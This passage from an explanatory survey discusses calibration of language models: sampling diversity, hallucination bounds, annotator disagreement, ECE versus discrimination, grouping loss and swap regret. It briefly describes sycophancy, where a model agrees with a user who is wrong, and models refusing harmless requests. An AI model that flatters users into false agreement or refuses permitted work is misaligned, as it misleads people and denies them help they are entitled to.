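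| To a requested distribution (probabilistic) | Spread of sampled outputs | The distribution the user asked for |
| To a range of valid outputs (distributional) | Spread of sampled outputs | A reference distribution, such as the range of people's opinions |
| About one's own ability (metacognitive) | Estimate of success at a task | Actual success |

### Random numbers and lost variety

When a user asks GPT-4o for a random number between 1 and 10, it may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. Hu and colleagues collect several such findings. Llama-2-13B-chat put over 60% of its probability on 5, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, asked for a name, chose "Avery" 40 times as often as its share of the US population. None of these outputs is wrong on its own, so grading answers one at a time would miss the fault.

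A model can have this fault and still state probabilities correctly. Hu and colleagues report that a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will repeat that figure if asked, but the probabilities it uses to pick "heads" or "tails" don't match it. For coins and numbers, an easy remedy is to let the model call a random number generator. The case for training is stronger where no simple program can do the sampling, for example when a researcher wants a thousand simulated customers with realistic names and habits.

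Often the user doesn't specify a distribution. Someone who asks what to read next may get an excellent suggestion, but if a million people ask and get the same book, the model has left out most of the good answers. According to Hu and colleagues, current models produce fewer distinct outputs than human writers on a benchmark called NoveltyBench, each stage of training after pretraining narrows the range further, and larger models can be less varied than smaller ones. Developers can raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, but this also makes the model vary its answers to questions that have one right answer.

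Someone also has to choose the target here. Matching everything people write would reproduce their clichés and mistakes, and matching what experts would accept differs from matching what the public would. Low calibration error against one reference distribution is no reason to expect low error against another.

### Estimating one's own ability

A model that has to decide whether to answer a question or look it up needs an estimate of its ability before it has an answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define calibration for this case. The model first states a probability $q$ that it will answer a given question correctly. It then answers the question $N$ times, with some randomness, and each attempt gets $a_i = 1$ if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The measure is

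$$\text{score}\Bigl(q,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\Bigr),$$

where the score is a proper scoring rule.

This is similar to confidence in an answer, but not the same. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 long multiplications right. If it gives each a 0.60 chance of success before starting, it is calibrated. Suppose it then checks its work and assigns 0.90 to 60 of the answers, of which 54 are right, and 0.15 to the other 40, of which 6 are right. These later estimates are also calibrated and are far more useful for deciding which answers to keep, but they come too late for deciding whether to use a calculator.

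Hu and colleagues put much more under this heading, including models that use nearly a thousand tokens to work out 2 + 3 and models that refuse harmless requests. Needless refusal fits poorly because it may come from overestimating the chance that a request is harmful, which is a judgement about the request and not about the model's own ability.

### One problem or several

The previous section left open whether these failures share a cause. Hu and colleagues' examples suggest that they often don't. In premature closure in medicine, for example, a model settles on a diagnosis without enough evidence. The model may be overconfident, or it may have suitably low confidence but give the diagnosis anyway because its policy favours responding over asking for more information. Better-calibrated confidence would help in the first case but do little in the second, so Hu and colleagues recommend a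 different remedy for each.

One kind of calibration can also improve while another gets worse. Hu and colleagues report that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes the model better at predicting the view most people hold but worse at representing how far people disagree.

Pres and colleagues offer a rival account of what the failures have in common. They argue that many are failures of self-consistency, meaning that a model's outputs on related inputs don't fit together. Both groups discuss sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Hu and colleagues describe it as too much confidence that the user is right, while Pres and colleagues describe it as an answer that changes with the user's stated opinion even though the question is the same. Both descriptions are accurate, so being able to describe a failure as miscalibration is weak evidence that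 miscalibration causes it.

Hu and colleagues recommend asking which distribution a model produces and which it should match, and that is still useful for every row of the table. But showing that calibrated answers help users doesn't show that a developer should train for calibration to text, and there is a proof that suggests they shouldn't.

### Why a model calibrated to text makes false statements

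The same probabilities can be used to predict text or to generate it, but Kalai and Vempala (2023) observe in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that these uses have different requirements. Their example is a sentence saying that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should treat such sentences as fairly likely, because people often write them. A model that generates them just as often is inventing people and events, and almost everything it writes will be false. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

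Kalai and colleagues generalise the earlier result by comparing generation with a simpler task, which is to classify texts as valid or not. They start with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. They then construct a test. Half of its items come from the training distribution $p$, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. Any language model $\hat p$ can serve as a classifier on this test if one counts a text as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Write $\text{err}$ for the share of errors among the texts the model generates, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") for the share of test items it misclassifies. Then

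$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|,$$

where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold. The quantity $\delta$ is a weak measure of miscalibration to text. It compares how often the model generates texts from $T$ with how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error because its probability is above the threshold. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates this one with probability above $1/|E|$, which is at least twice as often. The second is rejecting a valid text because its probability is below the threshold. If $\delta$ is small, the model must generate below-threshold texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of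 that probability, since each gets no more than $1/|E|$, so the rest must be on errors. The factor of 2 appears again because valid texts have half the weight in the test that they have in the training distribution.

For example, suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data, and people who write about it always give the right date. The possible outputs are 364 wrong dates, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. This is correct for the errors and incorrect for the true date, so the misclassification rate is one half. No output is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is then $2 \times \tfrac12 - \tfrac{2}{364}$, or about 0.995, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

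A model that always replies "I don't know" to this question makes no errors. But it puts all its probability on an output that people never write here, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model can therefore escape the bound by being badly calibrated to text. Pretraining works against this, because whenever a model's total probability for the texts in $T$ is too high or too low, rescaling it would reduce the training loss. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model would then abstain as often as the writers did, even though its gaps in knowledge differ from theirs.

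To estimate how much a model has never seen, Kalai and colleagues count the facts it has seen exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If one removes a fact at random from the training data, it is new relative to the rest exactly when it appeared only once, so the share of such facts estimates how often the next fact would be new. Call this share $\text{sr}$, for singleton rate. For questions with 364 wrong answers and $N$ training examples, the bound becomes

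$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

with a probability of at least 99%. The third term is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion. So if 20% of the birthdays in a very large dataset appear just once, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong or more. For facts that recur many times, such as the capitals of countries, the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. Nor does it account for every falsehood. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, although most real ones appear in many places, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models may be to blame there.

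Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple models, which predict each word from only the one before it, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts appearing exactly once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false outputs rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating part of the training data, in some cases as little as 5%. This cut false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations tested.

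Miscalibration isn't beneficial in itself, though. In Miao and Kearns's film models without added repetition, miscalibration and false statements rose together as the share of rare facts grew. Repetition helped because it moved probability towards facts the model had already learned well. A model that moved the same amount of probability to a single falsehood would be just as miscalibrated and make more false statements.

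### Poorly calibrated to text, well calibrated about answers

Kalai and colleagues conclude that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". The calibration they mean is $\delta$, which compares what a model generates with what people write and involves no stated confidence. Their conclusion is therefore not a flat rejection of what Hu and colleagues want, though it looks like one out of context. Kalai and colleagues' argument involves truth only because it assumes that the training text is free of errors. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in Kalai and Vempala's framework is a statement that the training distribution contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

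The model that replies "I don't know" about the missing birthday has the worst possible $\delta$. If a user asks it for the probability that the date is 7 March, it can still answer 1/365, which would be right over many such people. It is then perfectly calibrated about answers even though it is badly calibrated to text. Conversely, a model that gives every possible text the same probability has a $\delta$ of 0 but is useless.

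In the earlier version of the work, OpenAI proposes a remedy it calls behavioural calibration, which means following the answer-or-abstain rule of the open-rubric tests described above. A model with this property has to judge correctly how likely its answers are to be right, even if it never states a number. The theorem does not rule that out, so the remedy is consistent with it.

The two kinds of calibration overlap when someone reads a model's confidence from its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of generating "B" is then also read as the model's confidence in B. Suppose B has a 60% chance of being right. The most accurate policy is to choose B every time. If training teaches the model to do that, the token probability of B goes to 1, which is much too high as a measure of confidence. The model could still output "60%" when asked for its confidence, or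 a separate predictor could supply the figure. So training that rightly moves a model away from its training text can make one confidence signal unreliable without ruling out a good one from another source.

### When people disagree about the right answer

A question about someone's birthday has a right answer even if the model doesn't know it. Other questions are less clear. If a sentence says that a woman in a raincoat is standing at a bus stop, some readers will say it follows that she is waiting for a bus, and others that the sentence leaves this open. According to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), researchers traditionally treated such disagreement as noise, but later work has argued that it reflects real differences in interpretation.

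Test designers usually treat the majority's label as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this makes calibration error misleading. The paper uses ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs on which an earlier, smaller group of annotators had disagreed. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The paper compares the language model RoBERTa with an imaginary "oracle" that reports the exact share of people who chose each label. It also tests RoBERTa after temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one fitted number to make its probabilities more or less extreme.

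| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, recalibrated | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Share of questions with the three labels in the right order | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average distance from the human vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. If people split 60/30/10 on a question, it gives the leading label a probability of 0.60. The leading label is always correct by definition, so the oracle's accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only as high as people's agreement. To reach an ECE of 0, it would have to give the leading label a probability of 1 on every question, and its output would no longer show the disagreement.

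Baan and colleagues' title is stronger than this result justifies. The oracle's 0.60 is a poor forecast of whether the majority chose the label, but 60% of people do choose the labels it rates at 0.60, so it is perfectly calibrated when scored against one random annotator per question. Calibration still makes sense on such questions, provided the tester states which event the probability refers to.

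A model can be calibrated against a random annotator and still have the weakness of model A, which gave everything a probability of 0.80. For example, a model that forecast the average vote shares for every question would be calibrated but would not distinguish divisive questions from easy ones. Baan and colleagues therefore compare distributions question by question. The distance in the last row of the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. With votes of 60/30/10 and a forecast of 80/10/10, it is $\tfrac12(0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2$.

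On this measure, recalibration achieved little, because it reduced the number of nearly perfect forecasts as well as the number of very bad ones. Temperature scaling applies one correction to every question and cannot reorder the labels, so it cannot repair a forecast that ranks them wrongly. Vote shares estimated from only 20 of the 100 annotators came much closer to the full result than either version of RoBERTa did.

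The distance, which Baan and colleagues call a proper scoring rule, is one only if the vote shares are known exactly. With a single vote per question, it becomes the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards false certainty, as the first section showed. The Brier score, summed over the three labels and averaged over individual votes, doesn't have this problem, so it is the better replacement for most datasets, which have only a few votes per question.

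Developers can also train a model to match the full range of human votes. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) does this for language models that grade other models' outputs, replacing the majority label with the distribution of human judgements as the training target. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the rating of abusive comments. Where annotators disagreed about a comment's severity, a temperature-scaled baseline put most of its probability on one rating, while a model trained on the distribution of ratings followed the split among annotators.

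Whether that is the right target depends on the question. If 30% of people believe a popular myth, a model that gives the myth a probability of 0.30 is well calibrated to opinion but may be badly wrong about the fact. For a severity rating, there may be no fact beyond people's judgements, so the vote shares are a sensible target. The developer still has to decide whose votes to collect, because moderators and the people who receive the abuse may well split differently over the same comment.

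## What a low calibration error leaves out

Suppose a developer uses confidence to mean the probability that an answer is correct, which is the simplest choice, and makes a low ECE the target. Most critics of this plan agree that calibration is desirable. They object that a model can reach the target without its confidence becoming much more useful, or can reach it on one set of questions and miss it on another.

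### Calibration and discrimination across 80 models

Model A, with 0.80 confidence on every answer, had a perfect ECE and no discrimination, but real models might still tend to be good at both or bad at both. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 80 language models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The paper took confidence from token probabilities, from a number the model stated, and from hedging words such as "probably", which a second language model converted into a number. For each signal, it compared the models' ranking by ECE with their ranking by AUROC. The correlation was generally low, and close to zero for hedging words, so a model's ECE was a poor guide to how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

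The result for hedging words may be partly due to how Tao and colleagues measured it. Small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the second model tended to score such answers as very uncertain. Many of these answers were also wrong, so small models got good AUROCs without any real ability to judge their own answers. With the other two signals, larger models tended to do better on both calibration and discrimination. The near-zero correlation is good evidence that developers have to measure the two separately, but it isn't evidence that they conflict.

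Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reports a case in which recalibration improved one and left the other alone. Liu put the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, to an open model and based its confidence on token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The ECE was 0.182. Liu then applied Platt scaling, a form of recalibration that fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples:

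$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s + \beta)}},$$

where $s$ is the raw score and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two fitted numbers. The ECE fell to 0.021, but the Brier score fell only from 0.285 to 0.247.

A Brier score of 0.247 is poor. Another language model graded 54.6% of the model's answers as correct, so assigning a confidence of 0.546 to every answer would have scored 0.546 × 0.454, or about 0.248. Recalibration had removed most of the miscalibration, yet the recalibrated confidence scores beat that constant by about 0.001. Their AUROC was 0.599.

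### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

Platt scaling could not have raised that AUROC. When $\alpha$ is positive, the curve rises everywhere, so an answer with a higher raw score than another also has a higher recalibrated confidence. The AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it stays the same. A reviewer who starts with the least confident answers will also read them in the same order as before.

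A better ranking needs information that the old score doesn't contain, and fitting a curve to that score can't add it. On school maths problems, for example, Liu found that the highest token entropy in a response predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.724, while the length of the response reached 0.849, because the model tended to write more when it was failing.

The argument applies only to strictly increasing functions of a single score, and some common methods don't meet that condition. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, so answers on the same step get the same confidence, and these new ties can change the AUROC a little. Temperature scaling can change how multiple-choice questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives the three options of one question probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and those of another 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Halving the temperature makes the top values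 0.69 and 0.79, so the second question now has the higher confidence.

A larger exception arises when a developer changes the temperature before the model generates its samples. Lamb and colleagues measured confidence by how widely ten samples spread over different meanings. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, on a reading-comprehension benchmark, replacing the default temperature with a fitted one raised the AUROC from 0.590 to 0.707. The answers being assessed stayed the same, because they came from a separate run that always takes the most likely token. The gain came from the new samples generated at the fitted temperature, whereas ordinary recalibration only adjusts existing scores.

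### Groups whose errors cancel

A calibrated confidence can be wrong for everyone it applies to. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The classifier is calibrated, but the group could consist of one half in which everybody has cancer and another half in which only 20% do, in which case nobody in the group has a risk of 0.6.

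The name for this fault is grouping loss. Write $q$ for the true chance that one particular answer is right, given everything about the question, and keep $a_c$ for the accuracy among all answers with confidence $c$. The refinement term of the Brier score then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[a_c(1-a_c)\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-a_c)^2\bigr]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[q(1-q)\bigr]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

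In the cancer example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The risk in each half differs from the forecast by 0.4, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The other 0.08 comes from the half with a 20% risk, where nobody can tell in advance who will fall ill. Recalibrating the classifier would not help, because its calibration term is already zero. Only a classifier that distinguished the two halves could remove the grouping loss.

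We cannot observe $q$, because each case shows only one outcome. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a Brier score of 0.15 could therefore come from the best possible probabilities on an unpredictable problem, or from poor probabilities on a predictable one. They estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take cases with about the same confidence, divide them by features of the input, and compare the accuracy in each part. If cases with a confidence of 0.7 divide into equal parts with accuracies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss among them is at least 0.01, and a finer division might reveal more. They also subtract an estimate of the spread caused by slight differences in confidence within a bin. With this method they found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, notably on data that differed from the training data.

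Multicalibration is a stricter target that deals with groups directly. A model is multicalibrated over a collection of groups $\mathcal{G}$ if it is calibrated within each of them:

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p,\; x \in G) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every } G \text{ in } \mathcal{G},$$

where $x$ is the question. Perez-Lebel and colleagues credit the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who in 2018 extended it to every subgroup that an efficient procedure can pick out. The groups may overlap, so a question in Spanish about drug doses can count towards Spanish, medicine and arithmetic. Multicalibration also rules out the trick of attaching overall accuracy to every answer, because a constant fails as soon as two groups differ in accuracy. It therefore forces a model to discriminate at least between the groups.

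Measuring calibration within groups takes much more data than measuring it overall. Suppose a test has 2,000 questions, spread evenly over ten levels of confidence. Each level has 200 answers, but a group that makes up 5% of the questions has only ten answers per level. If the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from ten answers will typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

Somebody also has to name the groups in advance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for them instead. They train a network to place questions on a map, then average the difference between outcome and confidence, $y - c$, over each neighbourhood. This average is below zero wherever a model is overconfident. Mixing overconfident and underconfident questions brings it close to zero, so the training rewards maps on which the averages are far from zero. Giving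 every question its own neighbourhood would also produce such averages, but they would partly reflect chance, so the training penalises small neighbourhoods. On artificial data with one overconfident, one underconfident and one well-calibrated cluster, the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the map's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 base models and four datasets: medical exam questions, two general benchmarks, and pairs of chatbot replies for which the model predicts which reply people preferred. For each of the 48 combinations, they compared the overall calibration error with the error in the region marked overconfident or the region marked underconfident, whichever was worse. In 18 combinations, the error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held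 41% of the test questions on average. The regions didn't always match obvious divisions of the data. For example, the dataset of chatbot replies comes divided into a "helpful" and a "harmless" part, but for one Qwen model that division didn't reveal the pattern seen on the map.

The gap was smaller in the other 30 combinations, and some models were overconfident almost everywhere, so the overall figure is a fair summary for them. Always picking the worse of two regions also inflates the gap slightly, but the map came from separate training data, so chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The recalibration experiments are more worrying for anyone who relies on ECE. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling lowered the overall error but often worsened calibration in regions where it had been good. Correcting each neighbourhood separately improved the bad regions without this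 side effect.

Liu's results on TruthfulQA suggest that discrimination can vary between groups in the same way. Under Liu's first grading method, token entropy was barely better than chance at detecting errors over all questions (AUROC 0.520). The AUROC was 0.658 in 12 of the 24 categories and 0.395 in the other 12, where the answers with the most confident wording were more likely to be wrong. Each set contained fewer than 170 questions, and Liu admits that it would have been safer to fix the division beforehand. If the pattern is real, no single curve can recalibrate this signal properly, because it would have to rise for half of the categories and fall for the other half.

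### The same model for different customers

Grouping loss also explains why a model can be calibrated in one place but not in another. Suppose a clinic uses the cancer classifier, and nine in ten of its patients with a score of 0.6 belong to the half in which everybody has cancer. Then 92% of the clinic's patients with that score have cancer, and the classifier is badly underconfident, although the classifier itself is unchanged. A classifier without grouping loss would stay calibrated under any such change in the mix of patients.

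Jev is a good test of how much this matters because its maker, TypeSafe AI, sells it partly on its calibration. TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026 for small decisions inside software, such as where to send a support request. Jev picks from options that the customer lists, places a text on a rating scale, or gives the probability that a statement is true, but it writes no text. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), promises "calibrated probabilities" with all answers and calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. But he explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes discrimination. The overconfident model D, which attached 0.99 and 0.95 to its answers, would meet that definition.

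*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports independent tests of Jev on 37 public datasets. The calibration figures depend heavily on which answers are averaged and how.

| Jev's answers | ECE |
|---|---|
| 22 datasets with a choice among options, all answers pooled | 0.028 |
| The same 22 datasets, each counted equally | 0.061 |
| 33 datasets, the 22 plus 11 with yes/no questions, each counted equally | 0.074 |
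| Many yes/no questions at once about the same text, pooled | 0.168 |

Most of the difference between 0.028 and 0.074 comes from the weighting. Three large datasets supply 63% of the pooled answers, and Jev is well calibrated on all three. Counting each dataset equally raises the figure to 0.061. Including the 11 yes/no datasets, which average about 0.10, raises it to 0.074. The pooled figure is a good guide for a customer whose questions resemble the pool, which is mostly reading comprehension and topic labelling in many languages. It could be far off for other customers, since the error ranges from 0.003 for identifying a language to 0.279 for naming the emotion in a short message, where unreliable labels probably account for part of the error.

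The weighting also affects the comparison with other models. Deußer and colleagues gave the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that is not marketed for its calibration. On the 22 pooled datasets, its ECE was 0.063, more than twice Jev's. With each of those datasets counted equally, the two models are much closer, at about 0.068 and 0.061, and over all 33 datasets they are nearly equal, at 0.075 and 0.074.

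Jev's calibration was worse when the form of the task changed. When it was asked about many labels at once, most of which didn't apply, it gave "yes" an average probability of 0.209, though "yes" was correct only 4.1% of the time. Deußer and colleagues also tested it on games in which each move affects the next. On a slippery grid with holes, Jev's average confidence was 0.70 when it chose the best move and 0.69 when it didn't. In a text game about household tasks, its average confidence was 0.43, but it chose the same action as an expert program only 17.9% of the time. That figure may slightly understate how often Jev chose well, because the program searches for objects in a fixed order and other orders may be just as good.

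Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that even if Jev were perfectly calibrated on its maker's data, it might not be calibrated on a customer's. Two companies may agree on what counts as spam but receive different mail. Jev returns the same probability to both for the same message, so it may be calibrated for only one of them.

The strength of this argument depends on how the companies differ. Suppose they receive different mixtures of messages, but any given message has the same chance of being spam at both. Then a model that gave the exact chance for every message would be calibrated for both. Jev falls short of this because it has some grouping loss, as any real model does, and a better model would come closer. But the same message can also have a different chance of being spam at each company. An unexpected invoice from abroad may be routine for an importer but almost certainly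 fraud at a primary school. No model given only the message can be calibrated for both, so "can't" is accurate in this case, though too strong in the first. A customer can reduce the problem by describing its business in the request, which gives the model some of the missing information.

Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores that rank examples well, and recalibrating them with Platt scaling on a few hundred of the user's own labelled examples. This is easy for anyone who has the examples, but Molas also says that Jev's main attraction is that it works without any training data. The customers most likely to depend on the maker's calibration are therefore those who lack the labelled examples needed to check it.

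Multicalibration would offer these customers some protection. If a model is calibrated within each of several groups, it is also calibrated for any customer whose questions are a mixture of those groups, in any proportion. A maker could therefore publish calibration figures by subject, language and type of question, and each customer could look up the ones that apply. This wouldn't help the primary school unless the maker had included schools as a group.

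### Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Leaderboards put the same questions to every model, which removes differences in population. The models still differ in accuracy, which distorts comparisons by ECE, and Yang and colleagues show that the Brier score has the same weakness. For a model with accuracy $a$ that attaches the same confidence $q$ to every answer, it is

$$\text{BS} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q),$$

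which falls as accuracy rises whenever $q$ is above 0.5.

Yang and colleagues developed accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE) to separate the two influences, using three comparisons. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second keeps all the questions but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. If the accuracies are 0.90 and 0.80, each right answer from the better model counts 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89, and each wrong answer counts 0.20/0.10, or 2. In the third, both models rate the same pool, which combines their answers.

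Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones from the same family. They also compared models reasoning at length before answering with the same models answering directly. They used five datasets and three confidence signals. Depending on the signal and the type of control, up to 53% of rankings reversed in the comparisons by size, and up to 65% in the comparisons of reasoning with direct answers. The side with the lower raw ECE stayed ahead under all three controls in only 28.3% of 120 comparisons.

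That last figure overstates how unreliable raw rankings are. In a further 20.8% of the comparisons, the winner changed only when both models rated a shared pool of answers, which is a different task from rating one's own. Without that control, the raw winner still won in about half of the comparisons. Some of the reversals are also uncertain. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the raw and controlled results for the median reversal still disagreed in 91.9% of the resamples, so half of the reversals were less stable than that.

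Reweighting, which Yang and colleagues recommend as the default, can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. For example, one model might give every answer a confidence of 0.90 and be right 90% of the time, while another gives 0.80 and is right 80% of the time. Both have an ECE of zero. Reweighting the first model's results to an accuracy of 80% leaves its confidence at 0.90, so its ECE rises to 0.10. Comparing the models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong can instead make the second look underconfident. If the first model gets everything right that the second does, then out of 100 questions both are right on 80 and both are wrong on 10. Accuracy on these 90 questions is 89%, which gives the second model an ECE of 0.09 and the first an ECE of 0.01.

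A reversal therefore shows that the raw ranking depended on accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the controlled ranking is the correct one. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's 80% confidence on questions like these needs the raw figure, because they benefit even when the gap closes through higher accuracy. Some kind of control is needed to test whether reasoning at length makes a model better at judging its own answers, apart from giving it more right answers. Yang and colleagues leave open whether their controlled rankings predict which model works better in practice, for instance in deciding whether to abstain.

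### Replacing ECE with a proper scoring rule

Tao and colleagues call for metrics or training objectives that reflect calibration and discrimination together. Proper scoring rules already do this, so a defender of calibration can answer many of these criticisms by replacing ECE with the Brier score. In Liu's experiment, the recalibrated signal was almost useless, which was evident from its Brier score but not from its ECE of 0.021. The Brier score also rewards a model for telling hidden groups apart. If the cancer classifier predicted 1 for one half and 0.2 for the other, instead of 0.6 for both, its Brier score would fall from 0.24 to 0.08, while its ECE would stay at zero.

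The other objections apply to the Brier score as much as to ECE. It is an average over a particular set of questions, so a good score on public datasets gives a customer no more assurance than a good ECE does. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so the two perfectly calibrated models with accuracies of 90% and 80% score 0.09 and 0.16. Yang and colleagues found reversals under the Brier score too. A partial remedy is to compare each model with a constant forecast at its own accuracy $a$, which scores $a(1-a)$. Liu's recalibrated signal improves on that baseline by less than 1%.

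Accepting this reply also means treating calibration as one term in a sum rather than as the target. A developer who follows the Brier score should accept a calibration term that is worse by 0.01 if the refinement term improves by 0.03. Calibration still deserves attention in practice because its term is often the easiest to reduce. Liu removed most of it by fitting two numbers, whereas reducing the refinement term would have required a more informative signal. But the Brier score also fixes how much calibration counts relative to refinement, and that weighting may not suit someone with a particular decision to make.

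## What calibration guarantees to someone making a decision

Suppose someone can check any of a model's answers before using it. Checking costs 1 dollar and reveals any mistake, while accepting a wrong answer unchecked costs 10 dollars. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it unchecked costs $10(1-p)$ dollars on average, which is less than 1 dollar only when $p$ is above 0.9. A user who trusts the model's confidence therefore accepts answers with confidence above 90% and checks the rest.

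Suppose each of the four models from the first section gives this user 100 answers, 80 of them right. Model A assigns 0.80 to every answer, so the user checks them all, for a total loss of 100. With model B, the user accepts the 50 answers at 0.98, one of which is wrong, and checks the 50 at 0.62. The mistake adds 10 and the checks add 50, for a total loss of 60. Models C and D assign at least 0.95 to every answer, so the user accepts them all, and the 20 mistakes bring the total loss to 200.

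Recalibrating C turns it into A and saves 100. Moving from A to B, which discriminates better, saves another 40. Recalibrating D turns it into B and saves the full 140 in one step.

These savings depend on the stakes. The table keeps the cost of a check at 1 and changes the cost of a mistake.

| Cost of a mistake | User accepts above | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
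| 3 | 67% | 60 | 53 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 90% | 100 | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| 40 | 97.5% | 100 | 90 | 800 | 90 |

When a mistake costs 2, the user accepts every answer from every model, so neither calibration nor discrimination matters. When a mistake costs 40, C's overconfidence costs the user 700, but D's overconfidence costs nothing. D's confidence of 0.95 is still far too high, but it now falls below the user's threshold, so the user checks those answers. The two models' ECEs, 0.19 and 0.17, don't reflect this difference. A developer who doesn't know what mistakes cost its users needs a guarantee that holds for every possible cost.

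### Swap regret

The guarantee uses a measure called swap regret. Look back over a user's decisions and ask how much the user could have gained by consistently replacing each action with some other action, for example by checking every answer they accepted. In symbols, swap regret is

$$\max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[U(\sigma(a_i), y_i) - U(a_i, y_i)\bigr],$$

where $a_i$ is the action taken on answer $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome, $U$ is the payoff, and $\sigma$ is a rule that names a replacement for each action. When a mistake costs 10, a user of model C would have saved 100 by checking instead of accepting, so their swap regret is 1 per answer. Users of A and B have none.

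Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that predictions are calibrated if and only if no decision-maker who acts on them alone has swap regret, whatever their payoffs. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the meaning of calibration for a decision-maker.

Suppose first that the model is calibrated, and consider the answers it gives with 0.95 confidence. The user calculates the average loss from each action by assuming that 95% of these answers are right. Since 95% of them are right, the calculated losses are the actual ones, and the user has picked the action with the lowest average loss. The same holds at every other confidence level, so a replacement gains nothing at any level and therefore nothing overall.

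Now suppose the model is miscalibrated, so that answers with some confidence $c$ are right with a different frequency $a_c$. We need to find at least one user with swap regret. A user who can only accept or check answers may not have any, because one action covers many levels of confidence. For example, if each mistake carries a loss of 4, a user of model D accepts everything, for a total loss of 80. Checking everything would give a loss of 100, so this user has no swap regret, even though D is badly miscalibrated.

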